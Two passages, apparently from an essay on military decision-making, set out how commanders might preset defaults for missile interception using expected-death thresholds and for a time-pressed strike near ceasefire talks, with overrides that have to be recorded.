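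The missile crew can't do any of this in 40 seconds, so its commander has to make the difficult judgement earlier, when he sets the default. Suppose a real missile would kill 20 people in the town, while a friendly jet mistaken for one carries a crew of two. If the interceptor always hits, firing leads to fewer deaths on average than holding fire when the chance of a real missile is above 2 ÷ 22, or 9 per cent. Over empty desert, where a missile would kill 0.1 people on average, that threshold rises to about 95 per cent. It would be a mistake to use the same default for both places or to leave a frightened crew to work out the difference.

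A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical strike on an enemy commander in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. The strike would be lawful, but he is in secret ceasefire talks and is about to leave the compound. The headquarters may have only minutes to decide. If analysts have already checked the building, it can use that time to consider whether killing him is worth ending the talks. If they haven't, the default should be to let him go. A commander who overrides that default should have to record which checks he skipped and why. Otherwise, commanders will soon start calling routine strikes urgent to avoid the checks.
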